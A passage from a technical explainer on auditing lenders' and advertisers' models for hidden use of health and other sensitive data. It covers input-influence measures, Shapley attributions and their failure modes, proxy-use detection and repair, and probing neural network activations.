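| Visits to substance abuse sites | 81% | A rehabilitation center: 3,309 against 0 |
| Visits to disability sites | 75% | Mobility equipment: 1,076 against 0 |
| Gender set to male or female, then visits to job sites | 93% | Coaching for "$200k+" jobs: 1,852 for men, 318 for women |
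| Visits to sites about mental disorders | 59% | Not significant |
| Visits to infertility sites | 57% | Not significant |

Google's settings page was supposed to show users what Google had inferred about them. After the visits to substance abuse sites, the page listed no interests for any of the 500 browsers, although 16 percent of the advertisements they received were for the rehabilitation center. Datta, Tschantz and Datta suggest that remarketing, the mechanism in the Canadian sleep apnea case, may be the reason, because the center's website was among the 100 sites visited. The effect appeared again in three more experiments in July, a month after Google's agreed deadline for improving its monitoring of advertisers.

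The gender result is less robust, because four other experiments on gender found no significant difference. By July, the number of coaching advertisements had fallen from 2,170 to 48. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few for the test to detect a difference.

These experiments can detect an effect but can't rule one out. For instance, Google might have noticed that all the browsers shared an internet address and stopped targeting them. The researchers also could not tell whether Google or an advertiser was responsible for an effect. And because a website about one topic also covers others, the visits may have signaled something else.

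Testing a lender can be much simpler. If its model is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same application, one pair of applications that differ only in their pharmacy records is enough to show an effect. The auditor needs random assignment and a significance test if the lender keeps updating the model or staff make the final decision.

### Measuring how much an input matters

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, proposed a general measure of the size of an effect. The auditor picks a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of diabetic applicants whom the lender refuses. The influence of input i is

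ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same set of applications with input i replaced by a value drawn at random from the population. The random draw breaks the association between that input and the others.

Suppose 89 of a lender's 1,000 applicants buy test strips, including 80 of the 100 who are diabetic, and the lender refuses exactly those 89. The refusal rate among diabetic applicants is 80 percent. When the auditor replaces each person's purchase record with a random applicant's, the expected rate falls to 8.9 percent, so the influence of the purchase is 71.1 percentage points. If Q is instead the gap in refusal rates between diabetic and other applicants, the gap is 79 points (80 percent versus 1 percent), and the purchase accounts for all of it. If the lender had used only income, the purchase would have zero influence on both measures, however strongly it predicts diabetes.

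Changing one input at a time can miss a use of the information. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who buys strips or lancets, and the 89 buyers all buy both. Replacing the strips in one buyer's record changes nothing because the lancets remain, and vice versa. Each input alone has zero influence, although the refusal depends entirely on the two together. Datta, Sen and Zick tested a classifier that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and found that no single input had any influence on the result for more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated.

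They therefore also define the influence of a set of inputs. The auditor replaces the whole set at once with another applicant's values, which keeps those inputs consistent with one another. Replacing strips and lancets together reduces a buyer's chance of refusal from 100 percent to 8.9 percent, so the set has an influence of 91.1 percentage points.

### Dividing the credit

The auditor may still want to know how much each input contributed to that total. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, is the usual way to do this. It adds the inputs one at a time in some order, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over all possible orders:

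φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n inputs. S is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the influence of that set. For the buyer, whichever of strips and lancets comes first adds nothing, and the other adds 91.1 points, so each averages about 45.6 points.

Shapley values are appealing because they add up to the total influence, give the same share to inputs with the same effect in every combination, and give zero to an input that never changes the result. But the shares depend on how the data is divided into columns. Suppose a lender refuses exactly those applicants who buy strips, buy lancets and have a low income. If we compare a refused applicant with someone who meets none of these conditions, each input gets a third of the influence, so the two pharmacy columns together get two-thirds. If the pharmacy recorded the same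 purchases in nine columns, all of which had to be positive for a refusal, those columns would together get 90 percent.

When checking for out-of-context use, the auditor can avoid this by treating all the pharmacy's data as one player, all the bank's data as another, and so on. The pharmacy's share is then half, no matter how many columns it supplies. The auditor can also report the influence of the whole pharmacy record without dividing credit among players. This is the most direct measure, showing how much the decision would change if the lender had received somebody else's pharmacy record.

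### An unused copy of a used field

SHAP, a widely used software package based on a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, gives each input a share of the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. The calculation uses v(S), which now means the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The result depends on how the missing inputs are filled in. The conditional version draws them from people who share the known values. The interventional version, which some papers call marginal, draws them from the whole population, as quantitative input influence does.

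Janzing and colleagues show the difference with the smallest possible example. A model has two inputs and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. For a person with x₁ = 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
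| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. In the conditional version, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever input comes first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.25. In the interventional version, learning x₂ gives no information about the value the model will read, so x₂ gets 0 in either order and x₁ gets 0.5.

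Now let x₁ be a box on the loan form that asks about regular medical expenses, and let x₂ be a field the lender bought from a pharmacy. The model uses only the form. An auditor who uses conditional values would report that the pharmacy field accounts for half of the effect and accuse the lender of using data that its model doesn't use. With interventional values, the auditor would find that the pharmacy field has no effect.

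The conditional version can also hide a lender's misuse of pharmacy data. If the model reads the pharmacy field and the form is the copy, half of the credit moves to the form, which the model doesn't use. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that in general, with m redundant features, the one the classifier uses keeps only 1/m of its credit. A lender with ten copies of a pharmacy field could reduce the field's apparent effect from 0.5 to 0.05.

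The copies can be inexact. In a simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), an unused feature had a conditional importance of 1.28 because it was correlated with one the model used. Its interventional importance was exactly 0. The conditional values were also hard to estimate. For the correlated pair, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 70 to 77 percent of the time.

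The conditional version can credit a feature that the model doesn't read. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over this the "indirect influence" debate and cites Adler and colleagues, who are interested in the information a feature carries. On their view, such credit can be right because the decision still tracks what the feature reveals. Someone worried about redundant encodings may prefer the conditional version for this reason. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes the choice as being "true to the data" or "true to the model".

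An accusation that a lender used a particular field is a claim about the model, so an auditor needs the interventional Shapley value to test it. The auditor may also want to know whether decisions are associated with diabetes, whichever fields the model uses, and can measure that association directly. A conditional Shapley value mixes the two questions, so a reader can't tell from a value of 0.25 for the pharmacy field whether the model used that field.

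### Predicting the illness from the attributions

Feature attribution methods divide credit for a model's output among its inputs, and each input's share is its attribution. In the thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) uses attributions to test for "equal treatment". The auditor computes the attributions for each applicant and trains a second classifier, the "inspector", to predict Z from them. If the inspector scores clearly better than guessing, the model reaches its outputs differently for the two groups.

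This test is stricter than comparing outcomes. A person's attributions add up to the difference between their output and the average output, so if the full list of attributions is independent of Z, the outputs are too. But the outputs can be independent of Z even when the attributions are not. Suppose 10 percent of applicants have diabetes, and all of them buy test strips and none belongs to a gym, while everyone else belongs to a gym and buys no strips. A lender adds one risk point for buying strips and one for a gym membership, so everyone scores 1. The interventional attributions still differ. They are +0.9 for strips and −0.9 for the gym among diabetic applicants, and −0.1 and +0.1 among the others, so an inspector can use them to tell the groups apart. This makes the test useful against a lender that hides its use of health data by also refusing some healthy applicants.

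The test also ignores information the model doesn't use, if the auditor uses interventional values. A lender that holds full pharmacy histories but decides only on total monthly spending would pass, provided the total is unrelated to diabetes.

But the test flags acceptable uses as readily as unacceptable ones. If diabetic applicants earn less on average, the attributions for income will differ between the groups, and the inspector will detect the difference. The score also does not measure the size of an effect. If the lender cut the weights on strips and gym membership to a thousandth of a point, the attributions would shrink but still separate the groups perfectly. A high score is therefore a reason to look at which attributions the inspector relied on and then test those inputs directly.

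### Models built to fool the test

The interventional version's own weakness is that it creates applications no real person would submit. Filling in missing inputs at random can give a 22-year-old student the pension and prescriptions of an 80-year-old. A model can behave strangely on such inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this.

Slack and colleagues (2020) built models to fool SHAP and LIME. LIME, another popular method, makes many small random changes to one person's data and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. The lender could fool both methods by training a detector to recognize unrealistic applications. Its model would refuse people with signs of diabetes when an application looks real, but decide on income alone when the application looks like something a testing program made up. Most of the applications that SHAP or LIME submits look made up, so both methods would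 attribute the model's decisions to income while real applicants with diabetes kept getting refusals.

Switching to conditional values would make the test applications more realistic, but the test would again wrongly flag fields the model doesn't use. A better defense is to edit real applications realistically, by replacing an applicant's whole pharmacy record with that of another applicant of similar age and income. This gives the company's detector much less evidence that the application is a test. An auditor who can read the program can also look for the detector in it.

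### What even an honest attribution can leave out

A correct attribution may not tell an auditor how changing an input would change the prediction. Suppose two lenders' models each use only the number of packs of test strips an applicant bought, and that 0, 1 and 2 packs are equally common. For these three cases, the first model predicts default risks of 2, 4 and 6 percent, and the second predicts 6, 4 and 2 percent. Both average 4 percent. For someone who bought one pack, the attribution is the prediction minus the average, which is 0 in both models. Yet buying another pack would raise this person's risk score at the first lender and lower it at the second. An auditor who sees only the attribution can't tell which would happen, even with unlimited computing power.

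Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. For sufficiently rich kinds of model, including neural networks, a broad class of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behavior. Some questions can still be answered by querying the model. In the example, an auditor can find out what another pack would do with two queries. An auditor who can state the question precisely should generally test it directly instead of inferring the answer from an attribution.

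*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that the ranking can also mislead. For any number of yes/no inputs from four upward, there is a function and a person for whom an irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley value. "Irrelevant" here means that the input belongs to no minimal set of the person's values that guarantees the output. The function still uses the input for other people, so the result matters more for explaining a single refusal than for auditing whether the model uses the pharmacy field at all.

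Different attribution methods also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace many of these disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as a missing feature and what the prediction is compared with. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a checklist of ten items for researchers to report. An auditor's finding that "the pharmacy data contributed 12 percent" means little unless the auditor also reports these items.

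Retraining causes a further difficulty when two fields carry nearly the same information, because the model may rely on the pharmacy field after one training run and on the loan form after the next, with almost no change in accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. In a simulation with two correlated features of slightly different importance, their order flipped at a rate of 48 percent with one SHAP setting and 34 percent with another. Both settings became stable only when the difference in importance was large, so switching between them gave no real protection.

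*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* checks attributions by removing the top-ranked features, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. This is a sensible way to check which features matter for prediction, but it can mislead an auditor. If the lender's model reads the pharmacy field and the loan form contains a copy, the retrained model will use the form instead and lose no accuracy, even though the original model used the pharmacy field for every decision. The auditor has to test the original model to establish what it did, and repeat the test whenever the lender trains a new one.

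## Proxy use inside a model

Swapping an applicant's pharmacy record for someone else's can show that the record affects the model's output, but not how the model uses it. A model may combine several fields into an intermediate result that identifies people with diabetes, even if each field reveals little by itself. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta and colleagues describe a method that searches a model for any intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected information Z and also affects the output.

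### Simulated ignorance

A model simulates ignorance of Z if it computes nothing that tracks diabetes, or if any such computation doesn't affect its decision. Similarly, courts expect a judge who has seen inadmissible evidence to decide the case without relying on it.

In the formal definition, a "witness" is a part of the program where proxy use occurs. A program violates use privacy if the normative judgment oracle, in practice a person or a committee, rejects at least one of its witnesses.

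A violation can occur even if nobody is worse off. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), which deals with discrimination law, adds the condition that the proxy's use led to less favorable treatment. Leaving this condition out makes sense for privacy, since a Target customer who got a useful coupon because the store had worked out that she was pregnant could still object.

### Four ways to choose an advertisement

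Datta and colleagues use four versions of a retailer's program for choosing advertisements to explain what the method has to detect. In their example, prenatal vitamins and unscented lotion are associated with pregnancy, while alcohol and camping gear are associated with not being pregnant.

| Case | How the program chooses who gets the advertisement | Advertisements associated with pregnancy? | Proxy use? |
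|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Reads pregnancy status from the store's pharmacy records | Yes | Yes |
| Inferred use | Looks for purchases of vitamins or lotion | Yes | Yes |
| No use | Looks for a mix, such as vitamins or camping gear | No | No |
| Masked use | Looks for vitamins or lotion, but also picks other customers who ignore advertisements | No | Yes |

As with the lender that equalized its refusal rates, it is hard to tell the masked case from the no-use case using outcome records or simple queries. Only the masked program, however, contains a step that identifies pregnant customers.

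### Breaking a program into steps

A decomposition splits a program p into a step p₁ and a remainder p₂, which takes the result of p₁ as an extra input. Substituting p₁ for that input must give back p. Suppose a lender's program refuses anyone who earns less than $40,000 or buys both test strips and lancets. One decomposition takes "buys both test strips and lancets" as p₁. The remainder p₂ is "refuse if income is below $40,000 or U is true", where U is the result of p₁.

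The auditor measures the step's association with Z using normalized mutual information, d(p₁(X), Z). To measure its influence, the auditor applies quantitative input influence to the step instead of to an input:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))]

Here X and X′ are the data of two people drawn independently from the population. The auditor runs p₂ on one person's data but gives it the step's result for the other person. The influence ι is the chance that this swap changes the decision. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use of Z if it contains a step whose association with Z is at least ε and whose influence is at least δ.

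One example is the lender that refuses exactly the 89 applicants in 1,000 who buy test strips, 80 of whom have diabetes. The association is 0.47, as calculated earlier. The swap changes the decision only if one of the two people buys strips and the other does not, so the influence is 2 × 0.089 × 0.911, or 0.16. The lender's program therefore has (0.47, 0.16)-proxy use of diabetes.

### A lender that hides its use of illness

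Suppose half of a lender's applicants have diabetes, and a step U equals 1 for exactly those people. E equals 1 for applicants who are only comparing offers and would not take the loan. Each applicant has a 50% chance of being in this group, whether or not they have diabetes. The lender refuses an applicant when exactly one of U and E is 1 (U XOR E = 1).

| Applicants (a quarter each) | U | E | Decision |
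|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic, wants the loan | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Diabetic, only comparing | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| Not diabetic, wants the loan | 0 | 0 | Approve |
| Not diabetic, only comparing | 0 | 1 | Refuse |

The lender refuses half of the diabetic applicants and half of the others. The decision is independent of Z, so its association with diabetes is 0. Yet no one with diabetes borrows, because the only diabetic applicants the lender approves are those who don't want the loan.

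The step U matches Z perfectly, so its association is 1. To find its influence, the auditor replaces one person's U with the U of another person chosen at random. The two values differ half the time, and changing U always changes the decision, so the influence is 1/2. E has the same influence, but its association with Z is 0, so the method flags U and not E.

Overall refusal rates don't reveal this because they average over E. Among applicants who want the loan, the lender refuses everyone with diabetes and nobody else. Among those who are only comparing offers, it refuses everyone except those with diabetes, so the two patterns cancel out. An auditor with a record of E could find both patterns by comparing refusal rates within each group. But a real lender may have hundreds of columns, and the auditor would have to guess which column or combination to split the applicants by. The steps in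 the program's computation can suggest which splits to try.

### Why behavior alone cannot define proxy use

It would be simpler to define proxy use by what a model outputs for each input, whatever its code looks like. Datta and colleagues list four properties that such a definition should have:

1. **Explicit use:** if Z is an input and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use of Z.
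2. **Preprocessing:** suppose a model has proxy use, and its other inputs completely determine one input. A model that computes this input for itself, instead of receiving it, also has proxy use.
3. **Dummy:** adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
4. **Independence:** if the inputs are independent of Z, the model does not have proxy use of Z.

They prove that no definition can have all four. The proof uses three fair coins, X, Y and Z, where Y = X XOR Z. Any two are independent, but together they determine the third.

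- Start with a model that receives Y and Z and returns Y XOR Z. Changing Z changes the output, so the model has proxy use by the explicit use property.
- Add X as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy property, the model still has proxy use.
- X and Z determine Y, so let the model compute Y for itself. It now returns (X XOR Z) XOR Z and still has proxy use, by the preprocessing property.
- Applying XOR with Z twice cancels out, so the model always returns X. Z no longer affects the output, and the dummy property allows its removal. A model that receives X and returns X therefore has proxy use of Z.
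- But X is independent of Z, so the independence property implies that this model does not have proxy use. This is a contradiction.

Datta and colleagues respond by basing the definition on the program's text. In their version of preprocessing, they replace Y with the code that computes it and don't simplify the result. The resulting program, (X XOR Z) XOR Z, contains a step that reads Z. If an auditor replaces only the last Z with another person's value, the output can change, so the program has proxy use. The program X returns the same answer for every input, but it has no such step and therefore no proxy use.

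### Two programs that make the same decisions

This result has some merit, because a loan officer who reads a medical file and then corrects for it acts differently from one who never opens the file. But the applicant gets the same decision from both officers, and whoever writes the program can choose the version that passes the check.

The choice can hide a serious case. Suppose the masking lender's pharmacy data show only the chain and product code from the earlier example. Code 7 means test strips at one chain and shampoo at the other, and code 8 means the reverse. The four combinations of chain and code are equally common, and the buyers of test strips are exactly the people with diabetes. The lender can write its rule as a decision tree, a series of questions with a decision at the end of each path.

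If the tree first checks whether the applicant wants the loan, the branch for those who do refuses exactly the buyers of test strips. That branch has an association of 1 and an influence of 1/4, so the method flags it. But the tree can also check the chain first, then the code, then whether the applicant wants the loan. Neither the chain nor the code on its own is associated with diabetes. Each lower branch depends on whether the applicant wants the loan, or on that and the code together, and is also independent of diabetes. The method therefore flags nothing in this tree, although both trees make the same decision for every applicant.

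Datta and colleagues' software recognizes some equivalent ways of writing the same computation. For example, it ignores the order of terms in a sum, so it counts x₁ + x₃ as a step in x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Their theorem implies that no such improvement can make the verdict depend only on the model's behavior while keeping all four properties.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove a related result about rules that make the same decision about every real person. In their German credit data, no single woman applied for a loan to buy a car. A rule that approves single men buying cars would therefore make the same decisions about these applicants as a rule that approves single people buying cars, though only the first rule uses gender.

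They change the definition, calling a decision biased if every minimal set of facts that guarantees it either includes the protected feature or fits only people who share that feature. Under this definition, both car-loan rules are biased. But this approach depends on exact regularities in the data, and one application from a single woman buying a car would undo the finding.

### Detection

The detection algorithm measures the association and influence of every expression in a program and returns the expressions that reach both thresholds. Datta and colleagues wrote it for a small language with arithmetic, comparisons, logical operations and if-then-else statements. The language can express decision trees, linear models, rule lists and random forests, which combine many trees.

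The algorithm provably finds every instance of proxy use in a program, but only among the steps that the language allows it to separate out. This guarantee doesn't help with the tree that checks the chain first, because that tree contains no proxy use under this definition.

The number of steps in a decision tree grows in proportion to the tree's size. In a linear model, any subset of the terms can be a step, so a model with 90 inputs has 2⁹⁰ possible steps, or about 10²⁷. Testing many steps on one sample also produces some strong associations by chance. To reduce these false alarms, Datta and colleagues repeatedly split the data, search for proxies in one part, and keep only those that reappear often enough in the other.

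### Repair

If the oracle rejects a witness, a second algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant. It tries the witness itself and the smaller expressions inside it. If the witness is the condition of an if-then-else statement, it also tries the branches. For each candidate, it picks the constant that keeps the model most accurate and checks whether the witness has dropped below one of the thresholds. It then makes the successful replacement that reduces accuracy the least. Replacing the whole witness always works, and each repair makes the program smaller, so the process ends with a program that has no rejected witnesses.

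The repair can leave the suspicious condition in place. A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), describes the repair of a model in which a person's family relationship, such as husband or wife, stood in for gender. The algorithm kept the relationship condition, which largely encodes gender, and replaced a test of education further down the tree. This reduced the influence of the relationship condition enough for the model to pass the check.

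### Income, contraception and study time

For the main experiment, Datta and colleagues imagined a financial company looking for customers with high incomes. They trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset, about 48,000 records from the US census, and treated marital status as Z. They left marital status out of the training data, but the algorithm found a strong proxy for it based on the relationship field, which was essentially a more detailed version of marital status.

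The researchers then removed the relationship field and retrained the model. The new tree contained another proxy, which combined sex with being 31 or younger and having a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. Its association and influence were both about 0.1. If both marital statuses were equally common, an association of 0.1 would correspond to guessing marital status correctly about 75 percent of the time. Deleting three more fields could have made the model much less accurate, so they used the repair algorithm, which left most of the tree unchanged.

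Another experiment used a 1987 survey of women in Indonesia to decide which women to show contraceptive advertisements. Z was whether a woman was Muslim. One of the most influential steps predicted that women under 31 with below-average education and fewer than four children would not use contraception. The education condition alone was even more closely associated with religion than the full step was, and nearly as influential.

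In a third experiment, a model used about 700 records from Portuguese schools to predict which students were likely to fail a class, so an adviser could help them. Z was alcohol consumption. The algorithm found a step that combined little study time with a father's below-average education. Study time alone was more influential than the combination and nearly as closely associated with drinking.

The researchers also inserted a model that predicts students' drinking at random positions in a model that predicts their grades. The algorithm found it every time, as the completeness proof guarantees. The repaired model agreed with the original for fewer students as the inserted proxy's influence rose. This decline was roughly linear, so removing a proxy with little influence changed few predictions.

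### How the oracle judges each witness

Datta and colleagues acted as the oracle themselves. The table also includes two models for targeting credit card advertisements, where the concern was the use of health status.

| Decision | Protected information | Witness | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers to pursue | Marital status | Age, sex and capital loss | Unacceptable, so they repaired it |
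| Who sees contraceptive advertisements | Religion | Below-average education | Potentially concerning |
| Which students get help | Alcohol consumption | Little study time | Acceptable |
| Credit card advertisements for people with student loans | Health status | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| Credit card advertisements for existing cardholders | Health status | Income of $33,315 or less | Justifiable |

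They mostly asked whether the witness was relevant to the decision for reasons unrelated to Z. Study time, for example, affects grades whether or not a student drinks. They added that the father's education would have been a worrying witness if it alone had been the proxy, because the model would have been inferring a student's behavior from family history. An oracle may therefore need to examine the parts of a witness separately.

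The Indonesian case is harder because education may affect contraceptive use for reasons unrelated to religion, and an association with religion does not rule those reasons out. The witness identifies which condition the oracle should question, but not why that condition predicts contraceptive use. Datta and colleagues suggest giving such decisions to a company's privacy compliance team, which would include experts in law, ethics and technology. They also expect people to need other tools to interpret witnesses in more complex models.

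### An honest operator

The detection method assumes that the operator supplies accurate information and does not try to evade the check, but in the masked case the company deliberately hides what it is doing. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues acknowledge that "an intentional adversary" can defeat the way they break programs into steps. A company could do this, for example, by having its program check the pharmacy chain before the product code.

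The method is therefore better suited to a company examining its own models, where masking could arise by accident. The companion paper looks for a real example in the promotion exams of firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, which led to a US Supreme Court case. The rule had separate branches for two ranks, lieutenant and captain. Its association with race was 0.044 overall, but 0.051 and 0.060 in the two branches. These differences are small and come from only 118 firefighters, so they are weak evidence that combining the branches hid anything.

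### Access to the model and data on Z

The auditor needs white-box access to read the program's steps. Because companies want to protect their trade secrets, Datta and colleagues expect the auditor to be an employee or a trusted third party.

The auditor also needs to know who has Z. If nobody has recorded this, Datta and colleagues suggest inferring it from the available data. They argue that the auditor's purpose justifies the inference, just as a search engine may infer that someone is suicidal in order to show them sources of help. This argument addresses the ethical objection better than the statistical one, which is that the inference can distort the audit's results. If an auditor infers diabetes from purchases of test strips, test strips will look like a perfect proxy for diabetes even if they aren't one.

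Inferring personal information from other data can have the opposite effect. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), by a researcher at the American lender Upstart, explains that lenders usually estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. Errors in these estimates pull the measured share of a group toward its average in the population, so a real proxy can appear too weak to flag. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold for flagging to compensate.

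Unrepresentative test data can mislead the auditor in two ways. If the data contain an association that doesn't exist in reality, the algorithm may report a false witness, which the oracle can reject. If the data lack a real association, the algorithm produces no witness for the oracle to review. Datta and colleagues concede that their framework cannot correct this second error.

### Thresholds and rare signs of illness

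Someone must also choose ε and δ. Datta and colleagues compare this to balancing privacy against usefulness, and suggest starting with the witnesses that score highest on both measures. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but population averages can hide a serious effect on a few people.

Suppose 10 of the 100 diabetic applicants in a group of 1,000 buy insulin pump supplies, and nobody else does. A lender refuses those ten and approves everyone else. The purchase reveals diabetes with certainty and completely determines the decision. Yet its association with diabetes is only 0.07, because most diabetic applicants don't make the purchase, and its influence on the decision is only 0.02, because two random applicants rarely differ in whether they made it. If the auditor set both thresholds at 0.1, the lender would pass.

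Sharma found the same weakness in common measures of association. In one simulation, a feature had a narrow range of values in which 91 percent of people belonged to the protected group, but its ordinary correlation with group membership was only 0.02. Sharma's alternative is to find the value or range in which the protected group makes up the largest share of people, and flag the feature if that share reaches

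T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the population. B is the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. With B = 19 and π = 0.1, the threshold is 68 percent. Everyone who buys pump supplies has diabetes, so the test would flag the purchase. Using B makes the standard equally strict for groups of different sizes. A fixed threshold of 95 percent would require B to be 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent.

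This test measures only association, so the auditor still needs to measure influence. One option is to measure influence only among people who have the revealing value. For the ten buyers of pump supplies, replacing their purchase with a random applicant's changes the decision 99 percent of the time.

### Proxies spread over many terms

Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their software can miss a proxy made up of many separate steps, each with little influence. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, address this for models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results:

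Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

They let a step, which they call a component, include any fraction of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

The fractions matter because a mixture can reveal more than whole terms do. Suppose a risk score adds two terms, Z + W and −2W, where W is something harmless, such as age, and Z and W are independent and vary equally. The first term shares half its variation with Z, the second shares none, and their sum, Z − W, again shares half. But adding the first term to half of the second gives exactly Z.

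Yeom and colleagues measure association as the squared correlation between P and Z, and influence as the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's output. In this example, the component that equals Z has an association of 1 and an influence of 1/2.

There are infinitely many possible components, so the auditor can't test them one at a time. Yeom and colleagues instead use optimization to search for the most influential component whose association is at least ε. The exact version of their method can be hard to solve. A faster approximation never misses a proxy, but it can flag components that aren't proxies because it can overestimate influence. In their tests, it usually did so by a factor of three or four. Both versions ran in under a second on their data.

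An auditor can also exempt one input, such as income in a loan decision. A proxy is then acceptable if it stops being a proxy when the auditor leaves out the exempt input, and if it is not much more closely associated with Z than that input is. The second condition prevents a lender from using the exemption for income to justify a stronger proxy built from income and other fields.

Yeom and colleagues tested the method on two policing datasets. One came from a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They found only weak proxies for race, and much of that association came from a field for gang membership. But they could not get the police model, so they fitted their own linear model to its scores. Their model explained about 80 percent of the variation in the scores, so the police model may contain proxies that their search could not detect.

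The other dataset described 1,994 American communities, and the researchers used it to train a model that predicted violent crime from 90 inputs. They found a proxy for racial composition that combined 58 of the inputs and had an influence of 0.34. Its association with racial composition was at least 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the strongest single input, so checking inputs one at a time would have understated how well the model could track race.

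The same model contained a component with an influence of 14.5, meaning that its variance was 14.5 times that of the final output. The ratio was this high because other terms canceled most of the component's variation. Tschantz notes that the total-effect definition by Kilbertus and colleagues can permit a component whose effect is canceled this way, while the definition of proxy use still counts it. An auditor who finds such a component should check how much of its effect reaches the model's decisions before calling it a serious violation.

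### Later attempts on neural networks

Datta and colleagues could in principle write a neural network in their language, but the program would be too large to search. A network also has no obvious steps. It passes lists of numbers through many layers, and a single number can contribute to several unrelated concepts.

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes how to measure influence inside an image-recognition network. The researchers cut the network at a chosen layer and measure how much each internal unit affects a chosen output. They can do this for one image, for all images of cats, or for a whole dataset. To test for proxy use, an auditor would also have to measure whether the influential units are associated with Z. The auditor could do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict Z from the network's internal activations.

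*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the full procedure of finding an influential step, asking a person to judge it and removing it. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Their test case was a classifier built on a small language model to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

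The researchers identified 67 influential features. A person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and the researchers switched those off. They then tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

| Version | Output matches profession | Output matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After removing the features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
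| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |

The person's judgment replaced the measurement of association, so the method did not need training data that separated gender from profession. This could help with facts like illness, which lenders rarely record. But the result also depends on a person recognizing what each feature represents. The autoencoders missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in the network's activity, and a proxy could remain in that part.

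An auditor who finds no sign of Z inside a network can't conclude that the network lacks the information. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about embeddings, lists of numbers one network produces for other models to use. If several classifiers fail to recover a protected attribute from an embedding, another may still detect a relationship they missed. Deleting the whole embedding to see whether an insurer's prices change doesn't settle the question either, because that removes many other kinds of information too.

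## What a neural network encodes and what it uses

A large language model has no separate steps to test for proxy use, so auditors examine its activations. These are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates at every layer. Facts about the text often correspond to directions, which are particular weighted sums of these numbers. An auditor can look for a direction that tracks whether the applicant has diabetes, then change the activations along it and see whether the decision changes.

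### Training a probe

Suppose the lender uses a language model to assess applications that list pharmacy purchases. To train a linear probe for diabetes, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Collect applications from people whose diabetes status is known.
2. Run the model on each application and record the activations h at one layer, often at the last token before the answer.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that P(Z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b) predicts diabetes as well as possible. Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ converts any number into a probability.
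4. Test the probe on applications that played no part in the fitting.

The lender's model stays the same throughout. The auditor compares the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common answer.

High probe accuracy shows that a simple formula can recover Z from the activations, but not that the activations contain anything specific to the illness. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, probed for a concept in a representation that contained only the feature needed for another task. The probe's accuracy was about 50 percent when the concept and the task were unrelated, and it rose as they became more correlated. In the earlier example, 40 percent of diabetic applicants and 20 percent of the others have incomes below the lender's threshold. On a sample with equal numbers of diabetic and non-diabetic applicants,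 a probe that detected only low income would be right about diabetes 60 percent of the time.

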